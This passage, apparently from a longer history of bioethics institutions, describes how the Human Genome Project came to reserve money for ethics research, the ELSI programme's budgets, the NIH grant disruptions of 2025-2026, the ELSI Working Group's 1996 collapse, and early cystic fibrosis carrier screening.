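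Defenders of the principles also say that a government should not choose ultimate ends for people who disagree about them. Beauchamp and Childress hold that their principles come from a common morality that serious people in all cultures share. Evans objects that choosing four aims and leaving out others is itself a decision about ends, which the public never made. Engelhardt also doubted that such a common morality exists. Reason's *Uncommon Morality* reported that he told a conference that bioethicists "claim a consensus, but in fact there is only disarray."

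The book's readership is a bigger problem for Evans's account. From 1975 the institute taught an annual course that drew on the four principles, first to health professionals and later also to chaplains, philosophers and policymakers. A doctor who has to discuss a case quickly with a nurse and a chaplain needs a short common vocabulary, even if no official asks for one. The principles also spread to countries where American commissions had no authority. Evans therefore explains the commissions' style of argument better than the book's popularity.

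Evans's theory matters for independence because it does not rely on money as an explanation. Georgetown and a Kennedy chair paid the salaries behind the book, and neither patron had any obvious interest in replacing theology with four principles that a secular official could use. If Evans is right, scholars with secure posts may still narrow their questions because they want officials to listen.

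### The institute's independence and later years

The foundation's original funding was a fixed amount and was not enough, so Georgetown and other funders added to it. Edmund Pellegrino, who directed the institute in the 1980s, had to stabilise its finances. Because the institute is part of the university, it files no tax return of its own, and outsiders cannot follow its budget as they can the Hastings Center's.

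The professors largely choose their own topics within the limits of their endowed chairs' titles. For the library, NIH specified the work it wanted. The university now makes the appointments. Scholars publish and advise freely. For example, Hellegers submitted a statement to a U.S. Senate hearing on fetal research, and Walters later helped review applications for ELSI grants. Only Georgetown can close the institute, so it is more secure than a federal commission but remains subject to the university's priorities.

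Those priorities have changed. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics' current *About the Institute* mentions neither the population centre nor the reproductive laboratories, and lists new work on digital ethics and environmental justice. Beauchamp died in 2025. The Rose F. Kennedy Chair in Christian Ethics, which McCormick once held, has outlasted most of the original plan. The institute advertised the post in October 2024 and announced the appointment of M. Therese Lysaught, a Catholic theologian, in August 2026, according to its *All News and Announcements*.

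## How the genome project came to reserve money for ethics

The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute had to ask donors, foundations and agencies for money. In 1988 James Watson, who had just taken charge of NIH's part of the genome project, offered the field a share of a large scientific budget before anyone had asked for one. At a press conference on October 1, he told a reporter that the project would pay for studies of its own effects on society. Juengst (1996), who ran the ELSI branch at NIH from 1990 to 1994, writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that Watson made the decision alone and put the share at 3 to 5 percent of the budget. Watson explained that the problems already existed but that people would associate them with the project. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said.

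Two planning studies for the project, one by the National Research Council and one by the Office of Technology Assessment, had already warned that people could be denied jobs and other opportunities because of test results, and that social pressure could limit their freedom to decide about tests. Thomas Murray, who later headed the Hastings Center, testified at a congressional hearing on these issues in 1988. But Juengst writes that nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on these issues. He thinks the anonymous reporter may be the real hero of the story.

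### From a promise to a statute

NIH followed up on the remark by writing the share into the project's first five-year plan, which it drew up with the Department of Energy. The ethics programme was to study the project's implications, define the main issues and develop initial policy options, mostly through NIH's ordinary system of grants. Its share would start at 3 percent of the genome centre's grant money and rise to 5 percent over three years. It reached 5 percent in 1991, according to Dolan and colleagues. The Department of Energy reserved 3 percent of its own genome research money.

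Some of Watson's colleagues thought this was foolish. When he described the programme to the directors of the NIH institutes in June 1990, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson answered that the public was already worried and the cat was out of the bag. "But why inflate the cat?" the official replied. "Why put the cat on TV?" Juengst, who reports the exchange, explains that such scientists feared the programme might waste research money or, if it succeeded in getting the public's attention, turn people against genetics.

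Watson also had to defend the idea in Congress. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, sat on the House subcommittee that sets NIH's budget. By the 1990 budget hearings, he had heard from scientists who thought the ethics programme was a waste and from opponents of the genome project who thought it was a way to buy off critics. He pressed Watson to explain what the programme was for. Juengst described Watson's answers as "earnest, but anecdotal and programmatic".

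Obey's questions suggest that Congress had not ordered the spending, though people often say it did. Juengst corrects the mistake at some length, explaining that the subcommittee was as surprised and sceptical as everyone else. Even Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the programme for years, blur the sequence in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, where they write that the share quickly entered the project's funding legislation, first at 3 percent and later at 5. The chronology in Dolan and colleagues supports Juengst, since it shows that NIH was already spending 5 percent two years before a statute required it.

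For nearly five years, the reserved money depended on a director's promise and an agency's plan. After Watson resigned in 1992, his successor could legally have reduced the share.

Congress removed that option in June 1993 with the NIH Revitalization Act. The act requires the genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on "reviewing and funding proposals to address the ethical and legal issues associated with" the project, "including legal issues regarding patents", as Dolan and colleagues quote it. The minimum does not apply in a year when the director certifies to Congress that too few ethics proposals have met the standards of review.

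Later accounts word the clause differently. *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (Benowitz, 2014), an article for the genome institute's website, gives a version that reserves the money for research on "ethical, legal and social implications". Boyer and McEwen attribute to the act a longer passage about anticipating the project's impact and working out what protections people need. The statutory wording is narrower than either. It doesn't mention social implications, although the programme has funded a great deal of social research, and the only topic it names is patents. It also refers to proposals, which suits a grant programme but would fit a standing commission badly.

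The act therefore did little to the amount, since NIH had already reached 5 percent. It mainly changed who could reduce the share.

### Why Watson did it

The most generous explanation goes back to the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments until they could agree on safety rules. Juengst notes that the molecular biologists behind the genome project had taken part in that debate or started their careers during it. Many remembered it as a case of scientists policing themselves well, and some saw public discussion of their work as a normal part of the job.

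Watson fits this description only in part. He argued around 1970 that society should deliberate openly about new biology, long before he had a genome budget to protect. But he drew a different lesson from recombinant DNA than many of his colleagues. He signed the scientists' 1974 call for a pause, then came to regret it and argued that they had exaggerated the danger.

Watson published his fullest statement of principle in 1992 with Juengst, who ran the ethics programme. They argued that science both affects society and depends on it, so a genome project should consider its social consequences from the start. The statement is good evidence of the programme's official purpose, but weaker evidence of what Watson was thinking when the reporter questioned him.

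Another explanation is political. Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who had worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, interviewed the project's founders while they were still seeking money. In *The Human Genome Project*, he writes that patients' groups lobby for research on particular diseases, but no such group backed the genome project, which was largely the creation of molecular biologists and geneticists. He thought that public fear of genetic information and distrust of powerful elites could break up the support the project had won.

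Five percent of a project expected to cost $3 billion came to $150 million over 15 years, a modest price for reducing that risk. Dolan and colleagues report that people inside and outside the programme saw the money as an "unavoidable political tax".

Congress had not asked for the tax, so "unavoidable" is probably too strong. Watson may have expected such a demand and acted first, which would fit his remark about the cat. If the public was going to worry about genetics anyway, he could at least show that somebody was working on the problem.

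Spending on ethics could also be both self-interested and responsible. Suppose a woman with a family history of breast cancer refuses to join a genetic study because she thinks her insurer might see the result and cancel her policy. A law against such cancellations would protect her and give the researcher more volunteers. Juengst calls this reasoning the "crassest" form of Watson's position, but he doesn't think it is a bad reason to pay for ethics.

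The least flattering explanation comes from Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the programme's advisory group and resigned in protest in 1996. According to her account, relayed by Dolan and colleagues, Watson told a meeting on genetics policy, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". If the group did something, he hoped they would get it wrong. His ideal head for the group was Shirley Temple Black, a former child film star turned diplomat.

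Andrews is the only source for this remark. She had a grievance against the agency, but her quarrel was with Watson's successor, so she had less reason to invent something about Watson. Watson enjoyed shocking people and may have been joking. The group's first chair was Nancy Wexler, a psychologist from a family with Huntington's disease who had helped lead the search for its gene, and she was a poor choice for anyone who wanted an ineffectual celebrity.

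The form of the programme is more ambiguous. It consisted of grants to academics and an advisory group with no power to make policy. Someone who wanted talk without action would set up roughly this, but so would an NIH official acting out of habit, because NIH mostly gives grants.

Political caution probably explains most of the decision, though Watson was probably also partly sincere, given his earlier interest in public debate. Either way, he took it for granted that mapping the genome was worth doing, and this assumption carried over to the programme. As Juengst acknowledges, the programme was never going to fund a study of whether the government should have spent the $3 billion on something else.

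### The money since 1990

The genome institute (NHGRI) calculates the 5 percent on its extramural budget. The table combines figures, in millions of dollars, from Dolan and colleagues, Benowitz, and NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*.

| Fiscal year | ELSI money | Extramural budget | ELSI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.57 | | |
| Total to the end of 1999 | over 58 | | |
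| 2013 | 18 | | |
| 2016 | 18.9 | | |
| 2018 | 21 | 391 | 5.37% |
| 2019 | 21 | 405 | 5.19% |
| 2020 | 22 | 430 | 5.12% |
| 2021 | 23 | 437 | 5.26% |
| 2023 | 23.53 | | |

In 2021 the legal minimum was 5 percent of $437 million, or $21.85 million. The institute budgeted $23 million, or 5.26 percent, which was about $1.15 million above the minimum. In 2020 the margin was about half a million dollars. These margins are approximate because the source rounds the ELSI budgets to the nearest million, but the share stayed below 5.4 percent in all four years.

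The law required at least 5 percent for ethics and would have allowed 8 or 15. A minimum tends to become the usual amount because genome scientists, who far outnumber ethics researchers, can't compete for any extra dollars set aside for ethics. A director who has met the minimum can also point to the law when someone asks for more. The small excess over 5 percent may simply be a safety margin, since it is hard to make dozens of grants add up to exactly that figure.

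The programme's funding grows when the genome budget grows. That funding rose by about 31 percent between 2013 and 2023, but US consumer prices rose by about the same amount, so the programme could buy roughly as much research in 2023 as in 2013.

The budget that the percentage applies to matters nearly as much as the percentage. Dolan and colleagues describe the 1993 requirement as 5 percent of the genome centre's budget, while the institute applies the percentage only to extramural money, which excludes its own laboratories and administration. Congress gave the institute $663.2 million in total for fiscal 2026. Five percent of that would be $33.2 million, almost $10 million more than the ELSI programme received in 2023.

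According to Benowitz, the programme had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects by 2014, an average of about $660,000 each. Most of the projects began as scholars' own proposals. In 2023 such research received 60 percent of the money, and training grants that universities and young scholars had applied for received another 11 percent. The institute spent 22 percent on things it had planned itself, such as research centres, an online resource hub and a regular conference. Only 3 percent went to ethics studies built into large genome projects, where ethicists work beside the scientists.

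The reserved share protects the ethics grants well from the institute's own scientists. If a large sequencing project had run $20 million over budget in 2021, the grants would have been a tempting place for the director to start cutting, because they have few powerful defenders and laboratories can keep working without them. The law would have let the director take at most $1.15 million from them, and the rest would have had to come from elsewhere.

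The legal minimum does not protect the programme when Congress cuts the institute's budget. If Congress had reduced the same extramural budget by 41 percent, to about $258 million, the minimum would have fallen to $12.9 million. The programme would have lost more than two-fifths of its money, and the institute would still have complied with the law.

### Cuts and delays in 2025 and 2026

The 41 percent figure comes from a Trump administration proposal for fiscal 2026. According to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026), the administration asked Congress to cut the whole NIH budget by that much and to reorganise the agency's 27 institutes into eight, eliminating four outright. Congress refused both requests and kept the budget about level.

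The reorganisation was potentially the greater danger to the ethics money. The 1993 requirement is set at 5 percent of one institute's budget, and the comparison in Hutter's *Director's Update* (2026) shows no separate line for that institute in the administration's request. If Congress had merged the institute into a larger body, it would have had to decide whether the 5 percent still applied, and to what. A short clause would have preserved the requirement, but someone would have had to ask Congress to include it.

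The administration's request for fiscal 2027 is milder. It would keep the genome institute and give it $620 million, 6.5 percent less than in 2026. Three other NIH bodies would close, including the institute for minority health, and two institutes that study addiction would merge.

Congress refused to cut the NIH budget, but grants still went out more slowly than usual. NIH has to commit the money Congress provides to particular projects. WXXI News reports that in fiscal 2025 NIH ran about 44 days behind its average pace from 2021 to 2024, and that it was 42 days behind in early July 2026. By then three-quarters of the fiscal year had passed and NIH had committed only about half of its budget.

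Jennifer Troyer, who ran the genome institute's grant operations until she resigned at the end of 2025, was among those who described the delays. Grants used to pass through a stage called "Status 19" in a few minutes, so quickly that she hadn't known it existed, but then they began to get stuck there. Awards she had already signed came back because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. A health department spokesperson said NIH was committed to "responsible stewardship of taxpayer dollars".

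Troyer was talking about the institute's grants in general, not ethics grants specifically, but her account shows a limit of reserving a share for ethics. The law can require the institute to spend 5 percent on ethics without entitling any particular scholar to the money. An official outside the institute can stop a proposal even if peer reviewers rank it first and the director approves it. The institute can then meet its 5 percent by funding someone else.

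NIH also ended grants it had already made. In *Written Testimony* to the House oversight committee, Ginexi (2026) reports that at least 5,468 NIH grants had been terminated or suspended by April 2026. Over $450 million was still missing, even though courts had ordered the agency to restore grants. These figures come from one witness and cover all of NIH, so they don't show how many ELSI projects lost money. The cancellations fell most heavily on research into infectious diseases, vaccines and health disparities (differences in health between social groups). Health disparities research overlaps with ELSI research, which includes studies of who gets access to genetic medicine.

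Scholars could sometimes keep a grant by rewriting it. Jenna Norton, an NIH official speaking in a personal capacity, told R&D World (*NIH employees warn of 'institutionalized destruction'*, 2026) that staff received spreadsheets of grants containing terms from a list they were not allowed to see. Staff then had to ask the researchers to change the wording. She said the list came to include "social determinants of health" and "policy".

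The second of these is awkward for a programme that began with instructions to develop policy options. Consider a lawyer who has a grant to compare state policies on the privacy of newborns' DNA. She might keep the same project but call the policies "rules", or she might decide that the comparison is too risky and write about parents' attitudes instead. The money would count toward the 5 percent either way. The statute would give her little support, because apart from patents it names no topic the institute must fund.

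The programme's contact with its scholars also suffered. The genome institute lost its communications office staff, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the yearly report of the outside experts who now advise on ELSI research. The institute could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep one. This seriously hampers a grant programme, because scholars need to know what research it funds and when to apply. The advisers suggested office hours, more email, and publishing the programme's priorities in academic journals.

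They also asked for clear definitions of the administration's priorities, because universities were making different guesses about what work they could still do on health disparities. They said trainees needed help finding jobs that did not depend on federal money. And they thought it "imperative" for the institute to tell researchers that it still valued their work and had money for it. The group usually meets every quarter, but it had met only twice since its previous annual report.

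The institute has also lacked a permanent director. Fierce Biotech's *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs* reported that Eric Green, who had led the institute since 2009, left in early 2025 amid mass layoffs across the government. Vence Bonham replaced him temporarily, and in May 2026 Carolyn Hutter held the post, also temporarily.

The administration may not have caused everything that ended in these years. The programme's last three Centers of Excellence, large university teams in Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, had funding only through 2024. The institute had invited them to apply for that final round in 2020 and had promised nothing beyond it. By contrast, the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis, which runs the online hub, began a five-year expansion in September 2024, according to The Hastings Center's *The Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis (CERA) Human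 Genomics Research Hub*.

Other parts of the programme carried on. In January 2026 a notice advertised a newer type of ELSI grant, for institutions that receive less than $30 million a year from NIH (AIM-AHEAD, *Building Partnerships and Broadening Perspectives to Advance Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications*, 2026). The same month organisers began taking abstracts for the field's seventh congress, scheduled for June in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (UNC School of Medicine, *7th ELSI Congress*, 2026). The programme's staff meanwhile analysed all the projects it had funded in 35 years, more than 600, to look for topics it had neglected.

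The main calls for proposals have also survived. NIH (2025) posted the current version a week before President Trump took office. In May 2026 the institute's staff asked its advisory council to approve a renewal with only minor changes, described as simplifying the language (NHGRI, *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)*, 2026). Scholars would still propose their own projects, lasting up to five years.

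All four of the programme's research areas also have different names in the renewal plan than in the institute's 2024 list. Most of the changes look cosmetic, such as the change from "Genomic Healthcare" to "Integration of genomic data and technology into healthcare". But "Genomics & Sociocultural Structures and Values" has become "Norms, values, and beliefs about genomics", which no longer mentions social structures. This may also be only tidier wording, though a study of how poverty affects access to genetic tests fitted easily under the old name, and its author would now probably have to present it as research on healthcare.

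The current calls have a last deadline of October 20, 2026, and expire on November 19, according to NHGRI. Sweetspot, a website that tracks federal funding notices, lists November 2 as the expected date for the replacement.

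## The ELSI Working Group and its end

The ELSI Working Group was a small advisory group that belonged to the two agencies running the genome project. It first met in 1989 to suggest what Watson's ethics grants should pay for, and soon it was also proposing laws and regulations. Its chair resigned in 1996 in a dispute with the head of the genome centre, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

### From research agenda to policy

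The group began as Nancy Wexler and six consultants with backgrounds in genetics, law and ethics. One member told Hanna (1995) that Watson strongly wanted to include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project. This choice fits badly with Andrews's story that Watson wanted a group that would only talk.

At first the group had a modest job, which Hanna sums up as studying what should be studied. It planned grants, workshops, town meetings and educational materials. Its meetings were open to the public but not advertised.

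By Juengst's account, Watson responded to Representative Obey's questions in 1990 by turning a research goal into an agenda for making policy. Wexler and her consultants met in February and September that year to decide which issues most needed policies. They chose four: the use of new genetic tests in clinics, privacy, discrimination by insurers and employers, and education. Watson urged them to be "proactive", so they agreed to stay on and lead an initiative on each.

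The working group tried a different method for almost every subject. It asked the genome centre to fund trials of testing for carriers of cystic fibrosis, formed a task force on insurance, and wrote to the federal agency that enforces disability law in the workplace. The Department of Energy took the lead on privacy and commissioned a model law. In its first annual report, the genome centre also promised recommendations on the confidentiality of test results, minimum qualifications for clinicians and quality control for tests. Hanna calls these "awesome goals for an entire government, let alone a working group of seven people".

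### No staff, no budget and no route to lawmakers

The group had almost no formal standing. Federal rules treat working groups as temporary, and Juengst notes that under the law on advisory committees the group did not exist between its meetings. Wexler had a seat on the genome centre's advisory committee, but the centre's director could dismiss the six consultants at will. According to Dolan and colleagues, the two agencies paid for the group's activities from their administrative budgets. The group had no research staff, and the officials who ran the grants also organised its meetings and drafted papers.

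A charter would have made the group permanent and given it more authority. It would also have created a commission under the genome project, which Hanna thought could undermine the group's independence and look like a conflict of interest.

The route to lawmakers was just as unclear. At a hearing in October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked Bernadine Healy, the director of NIH, what would happen if the ethics programme came up with a valuable idea for a law. She answered that its reports were independent and available to everyone. When he pressed her, she said that the secretary and assistant secretary of the health department would first debate the proposal, which might then go to the White House through the budget office. The group could therefore publish a proposal without approval, but to win the administration's support, the proposal had to pass through several layers of officials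 who had no duty to act on it.

Wise's colleagues on the House Committee on Government Operations published their criticism in April 1992. They thought the ethics programmes supported research well but had no process for turning it into recommendations. They proposed an advisory commission, set up by the secretaries of health and energy and paid for with part of the ELSI grant money. The committee largely ignored what the Working Group was already doing, but said the group was too narrow to win over policymakers because insurers, employers and patients would have to help shape any policy that affected them.

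The Office of Technology Assessment added in 1993 that individual scholars set the programme's direction, so policymakers had little influence over which questions got answers.

Hanna's 1995 critique is the most detailed. She thought the group was too slow, and her main example was cystic fibrosis. The group held a workshop on carrier testing in September 1990, the genome centre invited applications in April 1991, and the grantees started work in 1992. The Office of Technology Assessment published its own study that August. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and most of the debate was over before the grantees had results.

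She also found that the group paid little attention to patents, commercial interests or conflicts of interest among genome scientists. Robert Cook-Deegan, a member, told her that the group had assumed other staff at the genome centre were dealing with commercial questions. Watson and Healy then clashed over whether to patent DNA copied from active genes, which contributed to Watson's resignation. The Working Group had concentrated on what insurers, employers and doctors might do with genetic information, and had little to offer when the controversy was about NIH itself.

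The group's omission of patents is more worrying for independence than the slow pace. Nobody seems to have told the group to avoid the subject, but it had left the genome project's handling of patents to the project's staff.

### The un-commission

Juengst agreed that the programme could not make policy by itself, but he denied that this was a defect, because different people settle different issues. Doctors, for example, listen to their professional societies and to clinical studies, while regulators respond to legal argument and legislators to organised constituencies. A single commission with one channel for its advice would suit only some of them. He also noted that the Working Group did no work as a body. Grantees and contractors, sometimes including members of the group in another capacity, had done most of what the four initiatives achieved.

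He therefore wanted the programme to build knowledge and a community of people who could use it. The Working Group would bring grantees together with policymakers, and the grantees would take their findings to anyone who could act on them. This network was his "un-commission". He thought it would last longer than a real commission, because commissions come and go and are "captive to the political process", whereas scholars can follow an issue for as long as the grants continue and say what they like about it.

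His best example concerns studies of families. A geneticist looking for a disease gene needs blood samples from a patient's relatives. Federal research rules did not answer questions such as whether she may ask the patient to recruit his cousins, or whether she may alter the family tree before publishing it so that nobody recognises the family. Scientists and members of patients' groups raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991, and a second meeting in 1992 showed that research teams had confident answers that contradicted each other.

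That October the genome centre and the NIH office that interprets the research rules asked geneticists, grantees and ethicists for better guidance. Their guidance became a chapter in the handbook that the office supplies to every research ethics board in the country. An alliance of patients' groups turned the chapter into a list of questions for families to ask researchers. Medical editors condemned the practice of disguising family trees, using arguments developed by a philosopher with an ELSI grant. The Working Group had not listed any of this among its priorities.

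The example is a good one, but it depended on an office that already had authority over research ethics and was willing to use it. No federal office had similar authority over insurance. The changes the group's task force wanted required an act of Congress, and grantees had no special access to Congress. A commission might have failed too, and Juengst lists several that did. Hanna's other objection is harder to answer. Only people who can write a successful grant application take part in an un-commission, and academics, she writes, can be "dangerously naive when it comes to public policy".

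Juengst had run the programme, so he had a stake in its reputation. He thought many of its critics had a stake too, because they wanted a new national bioethics body and had to show that nothing already in place could fill that role. Hanna had in fact co-written a 1993 article about finding such a forum.

### Collins, Andrews and the anthology

Francis Collins, who took over the genome centre in 1993, sided with the critics. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and felt personally responsible for potentially "putting thousands of women at risk of discrimination", as Juengst quotes him. In December 1993 he told the Working Group that it should become a proper policymaking body. Some people proposed funding this from the ELSI grants, but Collins paid for two professional staff out of the budget for his own new laboratories.

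He also enlarged the group to include clinicians, lay representatives and genome scientists. Some scientists had lobbied for seats because they thought the group had lost touch with their work. One of them complained that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it", meaning Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House effort on health insurance. A mission statement of December 1994 gave the group responsibility for proposing policy on genome research and its applications.

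Juengst thought all this was a mistake, because the group was preparing to act like a commission without a commission's independence, and the grants were suffering. The programme had shelved plans to support graduate training, and its staff had to defend historical and philosophical projects at greater length even after peer reviewers had approved them. His essay came out in 1996, the year the group fell apart.

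Wexler's term ended in 1995 and Lori Andrews won election as her successor. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and in February Andrews resigned in protest. According to Dolan and colleagues, she accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and its position statements. She also objected that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a voting member, a genome scientist whom the group had neither nominated nor voted for. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

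Collins was right about the group's legal position, and no rule protected the degree of self-government its members had got used to. But he had spent two years encouraging the group to behave like a commission, so its members could reasonably expect to decide what they published.

A grant would have given the anthology more protection. A few years earlier, NIH had cancelled an ELSI grant that outside reviewers had approved for a conference on research into crime. The cancellation became a national controversy, and NIH reinstated the grant. Juengst cites the case as the one embarrassing political intrusion on the grant system, and as a sign of how well the system usually works.

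Troy Duster, a sociologist who studied how ideas about genetics and race reinforce each other, temporarily replaced Andrews. He wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. Genetic tests were arriving long before treatments, a gap he called a "time-bomb". He therefore found it absurd to spend 95 percent of the budget on mapping and sequencing and only 5 percent on the social consequences, and suggested a 50:50 split.

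Taken literally, Duster's proposal would have multiplied the ethics budget by ten. It was probably more of a provocation than a plan, but ethics funding was small compared with research funding. By 1993 the ethics programme had paid out just over $10 million, and Juengst notes that one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received about as much in that year alone. But more money would not have settled the quarrel with Collins unless the group also got control over what it published.

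### The evaluation

On April 30, 1996, less than three months after Andrews resigned, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the Working Group. Its eleven members included James Childress, who had helped formulate the four principles; the genome scientist Maynard Olson; and Stephen Hilgartner, who had studied how the genome project set its priorities. Mark Rothstein, a law professor, and M. Anne Spence, a geneticist, chaired it.

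Dolan and colleagues call the review independent. Its members did all the interviewing and drafting themselves, although an official from the genome centre served as executive secretary. But Spence, one of the review's chairs, also sat on the council that advised Collins's centre, as did Duster, according to minutes from May 1996 (NHGRI, 1996). The Working Group was formally a subcommittee of that council.

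The committee finished in December. NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* supports much of what Andrews and earlier critics had said. It records "serious concerns" about the group's "lack of resources and independence", conflicts with the genome centre's own policy staff, and a failure by staff to share essential information. It also criticises the group for having a charge so broad that it confused people and for not giving the grant programme enough detailed advice.

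The committee noted strong differences of opinion about whether staff had withheld information and decided that it did not need to resolve them. Its report does not mention the anthology or the resignation, or address whether Collins had been right to use his veto.

The committee said that the "social bargain" behind the genome project included a promise of independent and critical assessment. It admitted that there might be no such thing as a "totally independent critique of federally-sponsored research housed within the federal government". It considered the office of the health secretary the best available place for such work because it offered "the greatest independence that can be achieved within government".

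The committee therefore recommended keeping a small panel at the genome centre and the Department of Energy to review the ethics grants, with members chosen for their expertise and not as representatives of particular groups. It also recommended that the director of NIH consider a way for all the institutes to coordinate their work on the ethics of genetics. It proposed moving policy to a new advisory committee under the health secretary, with 15 to 18 members and its own budget and staff. In support of the move, it cited the working group's task force on genetic testing, which on the NIH side alone was "a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council within a center".

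The remaining members of the Working Group resigned in expectation of the new structure. In February 1997 the genome council endorsed all three recommendations.

### Removal or transfer?

Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events without choosing between them. In the first, Collins and Patrinos ordered the evaluation to get rid of a group whose agenda conflicted with NIH's priorities. In the second, the evaluation moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it.

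In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, programme staff members Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of a "routine five-year planning process". They mention the leadership's frustration with slow progress on policy, but not the veto or the resignation. Andrews, by contrast, thought the evaluation might have been an investigation into her departure.

The review of the working group began within three months of its chair's angry resignation and almost certainly had something to do with it. The staff's explanation may be partly right, since the project did draw up five-year plans and the next one began in 1998. But the evaluation committee gave four other reasons for the timing of its work, all about the progress of genetics and its spread into medicine.

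This doesn't prove that Collins wanted the group gone. He had given it staff at the expense of his own laboratories little more than two years earlier. The House committee had asked for a higher-level policy body in 1992, when Watson was still in charge, so the main recommendation was not invented to suit Collins. A committee doing him a favour would also have had little reason to report worries about the group's independence and about his staff.

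What followed is hard to reconcile with the view that the aim was to move the Working Group's policy work to a better place, because no replacement was ready. The group had stopped advising by 1997, but the health secretary did not charter a committee until June 1998. That committee covered only genetic testing, one of the four areas the group had chosen in 1990. A committee for genetics in general followed in 2002.

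The committee's reasons were probably sound, and its advice also relieved Collins of an awkward group. Anyone's motives are less clear than the group's weakness, which was its dependence on the agencies. The agencies paid for its meetings and decided whether it would meet again, so its members could resign but could not carry on without agency support.

### The successors

The table lists the main bodies that took over the group's work, following Dolan and colleagues.

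| Body | Years | Answered to | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group | 1997–2000 | Advisory councils of the two genome agencies | Reviewing grants and planning research |
| ELSI Research Advisors | 2000–2012 | Genome institute's council | Advice on the grant programme |
| Genomics and Society Working Group | Since 2012 | Genome institute's council | Advice on the grant programme |
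| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetic Testing | From 1998 | Health secretary | Policy on genetic tests |
| Secretary's Advisory Committee on Genetics, Health, and Society | 2002–2011 | Health secretary | Policy on genetics in general |

LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute chaired the planning group. In its final report, in February 2000, the group advised the Department of Energy to employ more than one person on its ethics programme and observed that some scientists were still "indifferent or even hostile" to ELSI research. It also recommended a new joint group for the two agencies. The agencies did not set one up, and the genome institute formed a subgroup of its own council.

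These advisers accepted a much narrower role than Wexler's group had. In a 2003 paper they wrote that the genome institute had no mandate to oversee policymaking. ELSI scholars would produce knowledge, and the institute's policy office would explain their findings to policymakers. A grantee could still write to Congress herself, but official communication now went through an office that answered to the institute's director.

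Even so, in 2005 the same advisers told the council that the ethics programme could not, by law, develop or present policy recommendations effectively, which was close to the House committee's complaint 13 years earlier. They also implied that getting research to policymakers was part of the programme's mission, since its grantees knew the research best. The institute had just begun to fund large university centres whose duties included this work.

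The secretary's committees were further from the genome scientists and closer to politicians. When the second committee began work, Brickley's *US genetic policy panel forms* reported complaints that the Bush administration was filling science advisory panels with conservatives. The new members included a health lobbyist who had written speeches for the Republican leader in the Senate, and a founding member of the group Do No Harm. The appointments bear out Juengst's warning about commissions and politics, although a lobbyist may still give good advice on genetics.

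The separation from NIH was also incomplete. The second committee advised the health secretary, but it was based in NIH's Office of Science Policy. Dolan and colleagues conclude that few of the bodies that inherited the group's policy work were truly independent of NIH's priorities, and they think agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. They list no successor to the committee that ended in 2011.

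### Behavioural genetics after the veto

The Hastings Center's project on behavioural genetics won its ELSI grant in 1999, three years after the veto. In a report posted on ELSIhub, the council's ELSI advisers list it among a small number of grants on the genetics of traits and behaviours and describe its aim as open and informed public discussion. Collins still ran the genome institute, so he can't have objected to every study of the subject.

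Collins was most likely concerned that readers would take an anthology from the Working Group as the view of the genome project's own advisers, and that an angry congressman would complain to him. Hastings, by contrast, published under its own name after outside reviewers had approved the proposal, so Collins could truthfully say that the conclusions were not his. Dolan and colleagues do not give his reasons, and he may instead have thought the anthology was a poor use of money.

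The grant supports Juengst's view that scholars outside the government have more freedom than its official advisers. But officials had no particular reason to listen to the Hastings scholars. They had asked the Working Group for advice, so its book would have been harder for them to ignore.

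## What the ELSI programme changed

Officials were free to ignore ELSI scholars' work, but some of it reached decision-makers. The programme's supporters credit it with helping to bring about national advice on screening for cystic fibrosis, better treatment of people who gave DNA to the genome project, laws against genetic discrimination and a Supreme Court ruling against gene patents.

Claims about what the programme changed are hard to check. A study can come before a decision without causing it, and there is no comparison case in which the United States sequenced the genome without an ethics budget. Most of the people who have written about the programme's effects also ran it, worked for the genome institute or received its grants. Assessing its influence therefore means looking at who made each decision, what other information they had, and whether they were already moving towards the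 same decision.

### Cystic fibrosis screening

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs and shortens lives. As with sickle cell disease, carriers are healthy, but each child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. In September 1989, researchers including Francis Collins announced that they had found the gene and its most common mutation. Laboratories could now test anybody, including people with no affected relatives.

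*Framing utility* (Sturdy, 2022) explains why many geneticists did not want to start screening at once. The first test detected about 70 percent of carriers, so it would identify both partners in only about half of at-risk couples (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In about one couple in fifteen, one partner would test positive and the other negative. Because the negative result might be wrong, these couples would learn that they had a higher than average risk of having an affected child, about 1 in 500, and the test could not narrow that risk further. There were far too few counsellors to explain this to everyone. In November 1989 the American Society of Human Genetics advised against screening the general population until the test improved and doctors knew more about how to offer it.

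In 1991 the ELSI programme invited applications to study how to offer carrier testing for cystic fibrosis. It funded seven teams, which met regularly to compare notes and avoid duplication. Several teams offered a free test and counted how many people took it. NIH (1997) published summaries of the teams' work.

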